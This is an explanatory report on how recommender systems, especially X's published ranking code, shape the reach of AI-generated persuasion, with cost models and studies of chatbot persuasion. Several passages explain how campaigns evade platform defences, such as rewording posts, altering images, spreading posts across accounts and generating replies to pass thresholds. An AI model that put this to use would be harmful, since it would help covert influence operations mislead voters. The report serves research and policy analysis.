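# Recommender systems and the spread of AI-generated persuasion

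## What would it mean for distribution to matter more than generation?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video from a short instruction. It has made persuasive material very cheap to produce. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026) reports that synthetic content is now prevalent on most social media sites. Some of it is AI slop, low-quality material that people make in bulk, usually to earn money from views. Other people make synthetic content to get votes, donations or bank details.

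A post can persuade only the people who see it, and on the large platforms who sees it is mostly determined by a recommender system, software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes such systems as a response to overload: people upload far more than anyone can view, so attention is now scarce, as speech once was. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that who hears a person online depends in large part on these algorithms.

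The 100 regular TikTok users who donated their viewing histories for *SILC* (2026), a study of short-video delivery, saw an average of 332 videos a day. That figure is a rough measure of the limited number of places that every new upload competes for.

### One message, from writing to action

Suppose a group wants a mayor to lose an election, so it invents a story that she plans to close the city hospital and hides who is behind it. This is an influence operation, an organised and usually concealed effort to sway public opinion. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) list what such a group needs to have a language model do the writing. Somebody must have built a capable model, the group must have access to it, the group must have a way to spread the output, and the output must affect the people who see it.

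Production is now the quick part. The model writes two hundred versions of the hospital story, and an image generator adds a fake photograph of a boarded-up entrance. The group then posts the versions from accounts it controls.

The platform's software then removes some posts that break the rules and picks out a few hundred candidates for each user. In the next step, called ranking, the recommender system scores the candidates and puts them in order. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which favours posts that the system predicts users will engage with by liking, replying, sharing or watching to the end. The older alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In a chronological feed, the hospital story would reach the group's own followers and the followers of anyone who shared it. A ranked feed can also show it as an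 out-of-network post to people who follow none of those accounts.

Each showing of the post is an impression, or view. The post's reach is the number of people who see it, so ten showings to one person make ten impressions and a reach of one. Neither figure measures whether anyone read the post.

A person who reads criticism of a mayor may disbelieve it, believe it but not care, or care and still vote for the mayor. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and only then can accept it. The paper points out that most research on AI persuasion has studied only acceptance, because experiments are designed so that participants receive the message.

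### The persuasion product

A simple product captures most of this chain:

people persuaded = posts × views per post × chance of persuasion per view

Suppose the group publishes 1,000 posts, each post gets 50 views, and each view has a 1 in 2,000 (0.0005) chance of persuading someone. The posts would then persuade 25 people on average (1,000 × 50 × 0.0005).

Fifty views is close to the median for a YouTube video, which Ethan Zuckerman, who studies random samples of the site, puts at 39 in *How big is YouTube?*. The 0.0005 chance of persuasion per view matches a figure that Chen and colleagues use. In one of their experiments, a video raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. They then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of such an effect would remain outside a survey if the video were a YouTube ad that viewers cannot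 skip. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which gives 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005 per view. With the median answer, the chance is 0.007, and the same 50,000 views persuade 350 people instead of 25. The chance per view is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of ten, and the estimate of 25 people is useful only for seeing how the parts interact.

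If AI doubles the output to 2,000 posts while total attention stays fixed at 50,000 views, views per post halve to 25, and the number of people persuaded is still 2,000 × 25 × 0.0005 = 25. With total views fixed, the number of posts doesn't affect the result, because the number of people persuaded is total views times the chance of persuasion per view. Doubling either the total views or the chance per view would raise it to 50.

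The fixed total is a strong assumption. Even if a platform's users spend no more time on it, one campaign can still gain views by displacing other people's posts. That gain may vanish if its rivals double their output too. Only evidence on how much reach extra AI-generated posts get can show how accurate the assumption is.

The average of 50 views can also conceal large differences between posts. On the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, according to *Shorter Is Different* (2024), the top 0.1% of videos with at least one view took 58.8% of all views, and the bottom 80% took 1.6%. If the group's 1,000 posts followed that pattern, one post would collect 29,400 of the 50,000 views and the bottom 800 would get about one view each. Views were less concentrated on Bilibili, another Chinese video platform, where the top 0.1% took 28.9%. In either case, a campaign's result depends heavily on whether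 one of its posts becomes a hit. More posts might then be worth having because each is another chance at a hit, even if most get few views.

The factors count equally in the arithmetic, so their relative importance depends on how much each one varies in practice. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) argues that a widely seen post often reaches dozens or even hundreds of times the usual audience, while a very good message is seldom anywhere near that many times as persuasive as an average one. An ordinary message seen by many people will therefore usually have more effect than a brilliant one seen by few.

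MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) summarises a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They showed survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the change in people's intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated widely on Facebook in early 2021, then combined each prediction with the link's actual views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation had a larger predicted effect per view but drew only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, many of them from mainstream outlets, lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 46 times as much in total. The infectious-disease news service CIDRAP reports the estimated drop per Facebook user as 2.28 percentage points for the unflagged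 stories and 0.05 for the flagged ones.

The 2.28 is probably too high, since people read a headline more carefully in a survey than in a feed. The ratio of 46 is more reliable, because the same correction would apply to both groups of links unless people skim one kind more than the other. The study measured how many views each link got, but not why. A link can spread because a ranking algorithm placed it high in feeds, because a celebrity shared it, or because many people wanted to read it. The factors also affect each other. If cheap generation lets a campaign try many versions and keep the most engaging, generation has raised the views per post. Evidence that exposure matters more than persuasiveness therefore doesn't establish that ranking matters more than generation.

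### Three meanings of "matters more"

People who disagree about whether generation or distribution matters more are sometimes answering different questions. One is which step holds a campaign back because what it requires is scarce or expensive. Another is which step, had it gone differently, would have prevented more of the harm. A third, and the one regulators and companies mostly want answered, is where an intervention would change the most.

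For some incidents, the same step was scarce, was the likelier cause, and was the better place to intervene. In 2023 an AI-generated image accompanied a false claim on Twitter that somebody had bombed the Pentagon, and a brief panic reached the stock market. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan noted that year in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. The blue check on the hoaxer's account mattered more because it made the account resemble a news organisation, and several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers then passed the post on. Distribution was the scarce step, and because it had no easy substitute, it is also the better candidate for the cause. Twitter could have intervened by changing who got a blue check, whereas blocking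 the request at one image generator would have left the hoaxer plenty of other pictures to use.

For voice-cloning scams, which the same essay covers, the answers differ from one another. A scammer copies the voice of a relative or a boss from about a minute of recording, phones one person and asks for money. One employee sent 220,000 euros to a foreign account because he thought his boss had authorised it. No feed is involved, and a phone call costs almost nothing. A convincing voice used to be hard to produce, and it is mainly what deceives the victim, so generation matters more on both cost and cause. But Kapoor and Narayanan suggest filtering out scam calls before they arrive, which acts on delivery, and teaching people to recognise them, which acts on the audience. Somebody could consistently hold that generation causes this harm and that hardly any effort should go into restricting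 it.

### Which harms, and which ones researchers measure

Critics have blamed feeds for many social problems, and Brown's list includes hate, radicalization and addiction. Four harms bear most directly on AI-generated persuasion, and the product fits some of them better than others.

The idea that distribution matters more than generation fits political persuasion best, since the harm grows roughly with the number of people who change their minds. Polarization is a harder case. One form of it, affective polarization, is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. A single post is unlikely to widen that gap much, so the harm would have to build up over months of viewing. In financial fraud, the size of each loss matters as much as the number of victims, so a message that only one person sees can do serious damage.

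Loss of trust barely fits the product, because people can lose trust without believing a fake. Motyl and Gurley, in *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* (2024), suspected that exaggerated warnings about AI were feeding distrust of elections and of information online. They also cited Donald Trump's false claim that AI had inflated the size of Kamala Harris's crowds, a case in which there was no generated picture to rank or remove.

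Most of the experimental evidence on AI persuasion concerns what people believe, measured narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that studies generally ask people how much they agree with a statement before and after they read an AI-generated text or talk with a chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest sets of such experiments, with almost 19,000 conversations. Three of its four experiments measured agreement with policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. The fourth measured behavior on a small scale, by recording how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity.

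Their follow-up is a reason to be careful with any figure collected straight after exposure. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. These are average movements on a scale, so they do not convert directly into a number of people persuaded. The participants were also paid to take part, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Such experiments help researchers estimate the last factor in the product, but the researchers supply the exposure themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues recognise this when they warn that great persuasive skill "does not imply limitless reach". Much less can be learned from these experiments about polarization, money lost to fraud or the slow loss of trust.

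### Three answers on offer

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution is the bottleneck for misinformation. In their view, generative AI makes misinformation easier to produce but no easier to get into people's feeds, which is the harder task. They repeated the claim after the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Goldstein and colleagues argue that cheaper text generation could change propaganda by drawing in more actors and helping them write more convincingly for audiences whose language or culture they know poorly. Varied text would also be harder to trace than the copied-and-pasted messages that have exposed many past campaigns.

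A third answer is that audience demand matters more than either distribution or generation. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting shifts in public opinion will remain hard to produce at scale. They acknowledge that AI will help actors with few resources produce more than they could before.

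## How does a feed decide how many people see a post?

Each time somebody opens the app, the recommender system builds a new list of posts for that person. A post's audience grows as the post appears on more people's lists, and no part of the software sets the total. The invented story about the mayor and the hospital would have to outrank a different set of other posts to appear in each resident's feed.

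Feeds show most posts very few times. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) uses 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election from X, formerly Twitter. The posts averaged 2,108 impressions, but the median was 17.

X is a good place to see how this competition works, because the company has published much of its ranking code, first in March 2023 and again in January, May and August 2026.

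### From millions of posts to a few dozen

When a user opens For You, X's main feed, the system first gathers posts it might show. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the company's guide to the May version of the code, describes two sources. One, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. The other, Phoenix, searches the whole platform for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It uses one neural network to turn the user's past likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, and a second to turn each post into a list of the same length. It then returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

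The system then removes duplicates, posts that are too old, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

Phoenix also contains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from the language model Grok-1. For every remaining candidate, the transformer then estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, follow its author and so on. It also estimates the probability of unwelcome outcomes, such as the user blocking the author or reporting the post. In 2023 an older type of network made these predictions, using several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post. X says it has since dropped all the inputs its engineers designed by hand, and that the transformer now learns what is relevant from each user's history.

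The system combines the predictions for each post into one score, makes several adjustments, and keeps the posts with the highest scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's walk-through of the August code, describes how the system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows the user 35. The 15 extra posts allow for losses to another filter, which runs after ranking and removes spam, gore and other problem material.

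That last filter is stricter with out-of-network posts. Antipov (2026) explains in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the August release, that a post labeled as spam can stay visible to its author's followers while disappearing from recommendations to everyone else. The author still sees the post and gets likes from regular readers.

### How predictions become a score

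The score is a weighted sum:

S = Σ w·p

Here p is the predicted probability that the user will take a given action, w is the weight X gives that action, and Σ means the system adds up the results for all the actions.

Suppose two posts about the mayor could fill the same place in one resident's feed. Post A is the fake photograph of the boarded-up hospital, which people are fairly likely to like but unlikely to reply to. Post B is a question about which city services residents would cut first, so it gets fewer likes and more replies. The table includes only three of the possible actions.

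| Action | Probability for A | Probability for B | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 0.005 | 0.02 | 13.5 | 5 |

With the 2023 weights, A scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.0675 = 0.2175 and B scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.305, so B ranks higher. With the August 2026 weights, A scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.175 and B scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.135, so A, the fake photograph, ranks higher, although the posts and the resident are the same. A ranks higher whenever the reply weight is below about 7.7.

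Some of the other August weights are far larger. According to Antipov, copying a post's link to share it elsewhere has a weight of 20, muting the author −58.8, and reporting the post −234. The report weight is multiplied by the probability that this viewer will report the post, not by the number of reports it has received. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5), as people claimed soon after the release. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all. In the example, a 1 in 5,000 chance that the resident reports post A would lower its score by 0.0468 to 0.128, just below B's.

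A group that organises mass reports against a rival therefore can't lower the rival's score by a fixed amount per report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that coordinated reports might still do damage in other ways, such as through moderation or the data that X uses to train the model.

The weights also change often. In 2023 Twitter had already revised its file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* appeared. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, put the like weight at 0.708 by early December 2026. The weight on clicking "not interested" had moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72. If the repost and reply weights in the example are unchanged, A's lead over B has grown from 0.04 to about 0.07.

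### What happens after the sum

X then multiplies the score of each out-of-network post by 0.75, a small discount that can change the order when scores are close. If the resident follows B's author but not A's, A's August score falls from 0.175 to 0.131, and B ranks higher again with 0.135.

Another adjustment lowers the scores of an author's additional posts in a batch. The author's best post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and none keeps less than 25%. This would hold back a campaign that posted two hundred versions of the hospital story from one account, but not one that posted each version from a different account. Mick found a rule in the code, not yet in use, that would show only the best-scoring post when several accounts share the same image. A campaign with an image generator could avoid that by making a slightly different picture for each account,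 unless X's matching can recognise near-copies.

A third adjustment helps newcomers. In the August code, a post less than a day old with under 1,000 impressions, from an author with under 1,000 followers, could move up to around 15th or 16th place in some users' feeds. Mick reports that the follower limit was 50,000 by December. Without such a boost, new accounts would struggle to get the early engagement that helps a post spread. Both a real local resident and a campaign's new account can receive it, provided the account has no spam label.

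Early viewers' reactions affect how many people see a post later. According to codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, the January 2026 version scored a post again for every request, using its latest engagement figures, so early likes could raise the predictions for later viewers. Mick adds that a post's first like and its 32nd each give strangers another way to find it. Small early differences between two similar posts can therefore grow into large differences in reach.

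### What X's releases leave out

Each release of X's code has left out something different. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from a research centre at New York University, found that the 2023 code lacked key parameters, the full set of inputs, the trained model and the data. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in January 2026 to publish updated code every four weeks. The May release included a small trained model that anyone could run, but not the numerical weights in the scoring formula.

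The August release filled that gap and made the public code roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began testing a tool that shows users which labels it has put on their accounts and posts. But the release offers synthetic data and scaled-down settings for experimenting with the model, not real users' histories.

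An outsider can therefore look up every w in the formula but cannot know p, the probabilities for a real person looking at a real post, so nobody outside the company can use the code to work out how many people the hospital story would have reached. Some settings also differ between groups of users in X's experiments, and Mick could not find the final switch for a new rule that stops counting predicted replies to posts written to attract them.

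It is also unclear whether X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk said that X would invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The published code is good evidence of how the ranking works in general, but finding out which posts gain from it requires measuring live feeds.

### Meta and the short-video apps

Meta publishes "system cards" that describe how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. Much as on X, the system gathers the available posts, predicts what the user will do with each one, and combines the predictions into a score. The cards name many of the signals and predictions but give no weights. Without the weights, nobody could repeat the example of posts A and B for Facebook, or tell from the cards alone if Meta cut the value of a reply by more than half.

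Short-video apps depend less on who follows whom. TikTok said in 2020 that an account's number of followers was not a direct factor in its recommendations, and that it gave more weight to whether a viewer finished a video. An influence operation can therefore skip the slow work of building a following, because a video from an unknown account can reach millions of people if its early viewers keep watching. Success still isn't likely, since most videos on such apps get hardly any views, as the figures from Kuaishou showed.

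### When likes stand in for replies

Post A in the example overtook post B with likes and reposts, which each take one click. Li and Gao argue that this kind of substitution helps unreliable sources, and that it comes from adding the predictions together, whatever their weights.

Li and Gao sort engagement by effort, borrowing the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Likes and reposts count as fast, because people often click without reading. Replies and quote posts, in which a user shares a post with a comment of their own, count as slow. In a weighted sum, enough predicted likes can always make up for missing replies, which Li and Gao call "engagement fungibility". At the 2023 weights, 27 extra percentage points of like probability add as much to the score as one extra point of reply probability. At the August 2026 weights, 10 points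 are enough. They prove that any scoring rule with a fixed exchange rate between the two kinds of engagement puts posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so changing the weights changes the rate but still lets one kind make up for the other.

This helps unreliable sources only if their posts draw a different mix of reactions. To test this, Li and Gao labelled posts by the websites they linked to. They counted a source as low-credibility if independent raters judged that it often published false or misleading claims, and used mainstream news outlets as the high-credibility group. They compared 3,116 low-credibility posts with 6,853 high-credibility posts that had drawn the same total engagement. On the average low-credibility post, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes, compared with 46.4% on the average high-credibility post. The number of likes was almost the same.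 This is the firmest result in the paper, because it comes from counts of what real users did.

The effect on reach is harder to establish because nobody outside X can change the scoring rule and measure the result, so Li and Gao built a simulation. They trained a smaller version of the 2023 ranking model on posts from the election collection to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes. The simulation gave each post exposure in proportion to its score, with about 101 views for a post with the median score, then drew random numbers of reactions from the predicted probabilities. Li and Gao tuned it until the pattern of replies resembled the real one. As a check, they compared the simulated exposure with the impressions X had recorded. Low-credibility posts received 22.1% of the exposure in the simulation and 20.6% of the impressions on X.

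The researchers changed only the scoring rule. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 74.3% left low-credibility posts better off relative to high-credibility ones. Counting only replies and quotes, the most obvious remedy, barely helped. X's August 2026 weights made no statistically significant difference to the balance between the two groups and hardly changed the order of posts. The reversal of posts A and B is therefore possible but probably not typical, perhaps because posts that draw many likes usually draw many replies too.

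### A threshold for thoughtful engagement

Li and Gao's proposed fix keeps X's weights but makes the benefit of likes depend on replies and quotes:

new score = S × σ((S_slow − θ) / scale)

S_slow is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, and θ (theta) is a threshold the platform chooses. The function σ turns any number into a multiplier between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when S_slow equals the threshold, less below it and more above it. The scale sets how sharply the multiplier changes around the threshold.

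With the August weights, S_slow is 0.025 for post A and 0.10 for post B. With a threshold of 0.06 and a scale of 0.02, chosen only to suit the example, the multiplier is about 0.15 for A and 0.88 for B. A's score drops from 0.175 to 0.026 and B's from 0.135 to 0.119, so B ranks first despite the lower reply weight.

The effect was much smaller across the simulated posts. Low-credibility posts' share of exposure fell by 5.0% at a threshold of 1 on the simulation's scoring scale, and by 8.1% at a threshold of 2. High-credibility posts gained the exposure that low-credibility posts lost. Li and Gao found that the effect had the same direction in all 46 variations they tried, including different ranking models and different ways of dividing fast from slow engagement.

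The paper describes the result as narrowing a gap between the two groups. This is confusing, because low-credibility posts on X already averaged about a third as many impressions as high-credibility posts, and the threshold would put them further behind. The paper argues that unreliable sources get more reach than they would under a rule that required thoughtful engagement, which can be true even if they get less reach than reliable sources.

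The top 10% of posts were also the same with the threshold as without it, and the ranking changed mainly in the middle. Li and Gao present this as an advantage, since a platform could adopt the rule without disturbing its most engaging posts. It looks more like a weakness for reducing harm, because a false story that became a hit without the rule would probably still become one with it. In their check against real impressions, the top tenth of posts received 82.5% of simulated exposure and an even larger share of the impressions on X.

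The rule also doesn't pick out false claims, because predicted reactions contain little information about truth. Li and Gao had a language model rate 400 posts as misleading, unclear or not misleading, and the threshold moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the rest. They got a similar result with 851 posts that carried Community Notes, the fact-checking notes that X users write. Adding a small contribution from a text classifier trained on the 400 rated posts moved misleading posts down further without undoing the original effect, though they offer this only as a proof of concept.

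Li and Gao's simulation compared scoring rules with everything else held constant, but real feeds keep changing. Their model used 18 facts about each post and its author, where Twitter's used several thousand, and it was never retrained as people's behaviour changed. Neither the simulated users nor the people writing the posts adapted to the new rule. Only 2.2% of the posts in the collection had a credibility label, and all of them concerned one election on one platform.

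Li and Gao's finding that a platform would lose no engagement needs particular caution because they calculated engagement from the ranking model's own predictions. At a threshold of 1, expected engagement per view rose by about 17%, but their rule moves exposure towards posts with higher predictions, so some gain was almost guaranteed. They suggest a field test with a willing platform, which would show how real users respond.

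They also expect the threshold to be harder to manipulate than the present formula, because thoughtful replies are much harder for an adversary to produce than clicks. Language models have narrowed that difference, since a campaign can now generate hundreds of different, sensible-looking replies to its own posts. If those replies lead the ranking model to predict more conversation, the posts could pass the threshold. Mick reports that X's spam checks already include a 30-day label for such replies, called "llm slop".

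## What does cheaper content change when attention is scarce?

Propaganda posts were cheap before anyone used a language model to write them. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) estimated the cost of human-written posts from press reports and job advertisements for Russian operations. One operation, Cyber Front Z, offered writers between $1.41 and $2.78 an hour and expected 200 comments a shift. Across all the operations, the estimates ranged from $0.06 to $1.91 per post and averaged $0.44. A language model could write a post for about $0.01 at 2023 prices.

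Most campaigns would want a person to check the model's work, and the checking then costs more than the model does. Musser's formula for the price of a usable post is:

(w / (α × L) + IC) / p

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, and α is how many times faster that person can check a post than write one. IC is the cost of running the model for one post, and p is the share of its posts that are good enough to use. If a hand-written post costs $0.44, checking is four times as fast as writing, running the model costs $0.01 per post, and half the posts are usable, each usable post costs (0.11 + 0.01) / 0.5 = $0.24. With a highly reliable model, the saving can reach 70%. Models have improved much since 2023, so p is probably much closer to 1 now, and a campaign that doesn't care about quality can skip the checking.

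For the group attacking the mayor, 1,000 hand-written posts would have cost $440, and 1,000 unchecked posts from a model cost $10. Estimates of the price of attention vary. Campaign professionals told Chen and colleagues that 1,000 views of a YouTube advertisement cost about $50 in the 2024 election season. At that price, the group's 50,000 views would cost $2,500. At Google's own figures of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, they would cost $135 to $405, less than writing the posts by hand. So attention may not have been the larger expense for every campaign before AI, but it almost certainly is now. A group that hides its identity also has to run fake accounts, which Musser notes can cost some operations more than the content.

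### The case that distribution is the bottleneck

Kapoor and Narayanan base their 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on the view that AI lowers the cost of producing content but not the cost of distributing it. Their main example is the Pentagon hoax. A digital artist could have made a more convincing picture in ten minutes, but that would not have provided the blue check that helped the post spread. Arlington County's fire department debunked the image soon after it appeared, so it had to spread fast to do any damage.

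Kapoor and Narayanan see the same pattern in spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a message tailored to one victim. A model can write a convincing email from little more than the victim's name and occupation. But mail filters also examine the sender and any link or attachment, which better prose doesn't change. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, their summary of the essay, that AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

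An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute after the 2024 elections examined 39 deceptive uses of AI from a database kept by the magazine WIRED. It estimated that making something similar with voice actors, video editors or Photoshop would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. That is good evidence that these particular fakes didn't depend on AI. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference to how many fakes people produced, since a few hundred dollars is very little for a political party but quite a lot for an individual.

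The two have since applied similar reasoning to AI misuse in general. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they favour protecting the targets of attacks over limiting who can obtain a powerful model. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread too widely for such limits to work.

### New propagandists, new languages, endless versions

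Even a small average saving can matter a great deal to people who could not afford the old price. Goldstein and colleagues expected lower costs to favour these newcomers, as well as firms that automate propaganda and sell it to clients. They also expected expensive tactics to become routine, such as testing a message on several platforms to see where it works.

The saving is probably largest when a group wants to reach people whose language it doesn't know. Suppose a fifth of the city's residents read mainly Vietnamese and nobody in the group knows the language. The group would once have had to find someone to write 200 posts in Vietnamese, pay them and trust them to keep quiet. A model can now write the posts for about $2.

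For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India about how AI was being used around the two countries' 2024 elections. They spoke to fact-checkers, officials, political consultants and influencers, among others. The fact-checkers and others working against propaganda had expected mostly fake videos of candidates but saw relatively few. AI was more useful for translating messages, adapting them to other formats and avoiding detection. Some campaigns reworded one message many times so that neither people nor software would recognise the copies. Researchers call this AIPasta, after "copypasta", the older practice of pasting the same text in many places.

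Daepp and colleagues also disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan about what limits deceptive fakes. In India, social context affected whether a message caught on, and creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to praise a candidate, because a deceptive attack could bring a lawsuit or ruin their reputation. These risks deter people who have something to lose in the country concerned. They do much less to deter a foreign operation, so cheap generation may be most valuable to actors whom nobody can sue or embarrass.

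Interviews can establish that people use a technique, but not how many people the reworded posts reached or how much of the same work a campaign would otherwise have done by hand.

One reader who commented on Kapoor and Narayanan's summary thought they had missed that a model can now write a different message for each person and keep answering that person's replies, which no team of human writers could do for a whole electorate. On personalized messages, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the systems that choose who sees a message are separate from the model that writes it, and that studies of targeted political messages have found small and inconsistent gains. Their argument doesn't address conversation, which doesn't depend on winning a place in a feed.

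### Would people consume more if they could?

Simon and colleagues' main argument is that extra misinformation raises consumption only if some people want false stories and can't find enough of them. This would hold even if distribution cost nothing. False stories are already free and plentiful, and many go unnoticed. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation, while a small and very active group consumes most of it. People in that group seek out false stories because they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. They don't have better access to these stories than anyone else.

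Conspiracy theories are more popular in more corrupt countries, even though people can find them online almost anywhere, which also suggests that availability alone doesn't determine their popularity. AI can help journalists as well as people who spread misinformation. Simon and colleagues cite an estimate that AI would have to improve the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation, because reliable news makes up so much more of what people read.

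*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes an advertising campaign that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The campaign changed turnout slightly, by much less than commentators often assume such campaigns do. This suggests that wide and repeated distribution does not guarantee a large effect.

Simon and Altay are also unconvinced that AI will flood the information environment and leave people confused. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and an outlet that used AI to mislead its audience would risk losing that audience. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets.

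The demand argument works best for people who search for what they read. A ranked feed also shows people posts they didn't ask for, from accounts they don't follow. Someone who didn't want any political news can come across the story about the mayor between two cooking videos, and will have been exposed to it before deciding whether to scroll past.

The argument is also weaker where a topic is new. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect in a "data void", a subject with little other information available, though they see no clear reason why it would outperform authentic material even there. It might do so in the hospital story. Nobody has proposed closing the hospital, so there is no authentic reporting on the closure, and a resident who looks it up may find only the group's posts until a local newspaper or the mayor's office responds.

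By 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan had moved some way towards the demand view. They wrote that successful misinformation mostly targets people who already agree with it, and that the extra supply "is competing for the same eyeballs". They thought this applied best to close, polarized races in which both sides already reach voters well. Simon and Altay also call getting seen "the main bottleneck", so the two arguments are now close. But the bottleneck view implies that propaganda would spread much further if distribution became easier, while the demand view implies that most people would still ignore it.

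### The price of a persuaded voter

In Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon objects that experiments on AI persuasion pay people to talk to the AI, whereas a real campaign has to find its own audience. Chen and colleagues had already found, in two survey experiments with 10,417 people, that a chatbot changed political views about as much as a campaign video did. They had then tried to estimate what each method would cost outside a survey, including the cost of finding an audience.

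Their advertisement costs 5 cents per view, at the professionals' price of $50 per 1,000 views. They assumed that each view has a 0.0005 chance of persuading a voter, so one persuaded voter costs $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

To measure the chatbot's cost, the researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to chat, and 55 people did. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents to run the model. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost to $2.64, and recruiting on Prolific, a paid survey website, lowered it to $2.39. If each conversation has the full lasting effect of 5 percentage points, persuading one voter takes 20 conversations, which would cost $74 with the original advertisements, $53 with the $1 offer or $48 through Prolific.

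Nearly all of this money was spent on getting people to talk. The model accounted for about 2% of the cost in the cheapest case and just over 1% in the most expensive. If the model had been free, the $74 would have fallen to $73.

The chatbot looks cheaper than the advertisement only because Chen and colleagues kept 100% of the chatbot's survey effect and 1% of the advertisement's, an imbalance they list among the study's limitations. If the advertisement instead keeps 14% of its effect, the median in their expert survey, it costs 0.05 / 0.007, or about $7 per persuaded voter. This report calculated that figure with their formula, and the table applies the same arithmetic to the chatbot. Only the $100, $48 and $74 are Chen and colleagues' own estimates.

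| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot, recruited on Prolific | Chatbot, recruited by unpaid Meta invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48 | $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 | $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 | $7,360 |

The advertisement costs less per voter than even the cheapest chatbot result if more than about 2% of its effect survives, even though the comparison assumes that the chatbot keeps its full effect. The comparison also uses a price at the high end for the advertisement. With Google's figures, the advertisement costs $5 to $16 per voter when 1% of its effect survives.

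Reading straight across a row of the table probably understates the chatbot's effect. People who choose to chat and type replies are paying more attention than people waiting for a YouTube video to start, so more of the effect should remain. It should still be discounted somewhat, because when Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, the people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came through Meta.

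Chatbots were also hard to use on a large scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 (less than 1%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. Reaching all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 American users would persuade about 5,500 of them. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 if 1% of the effect survives, or 294,000 if 14% does.

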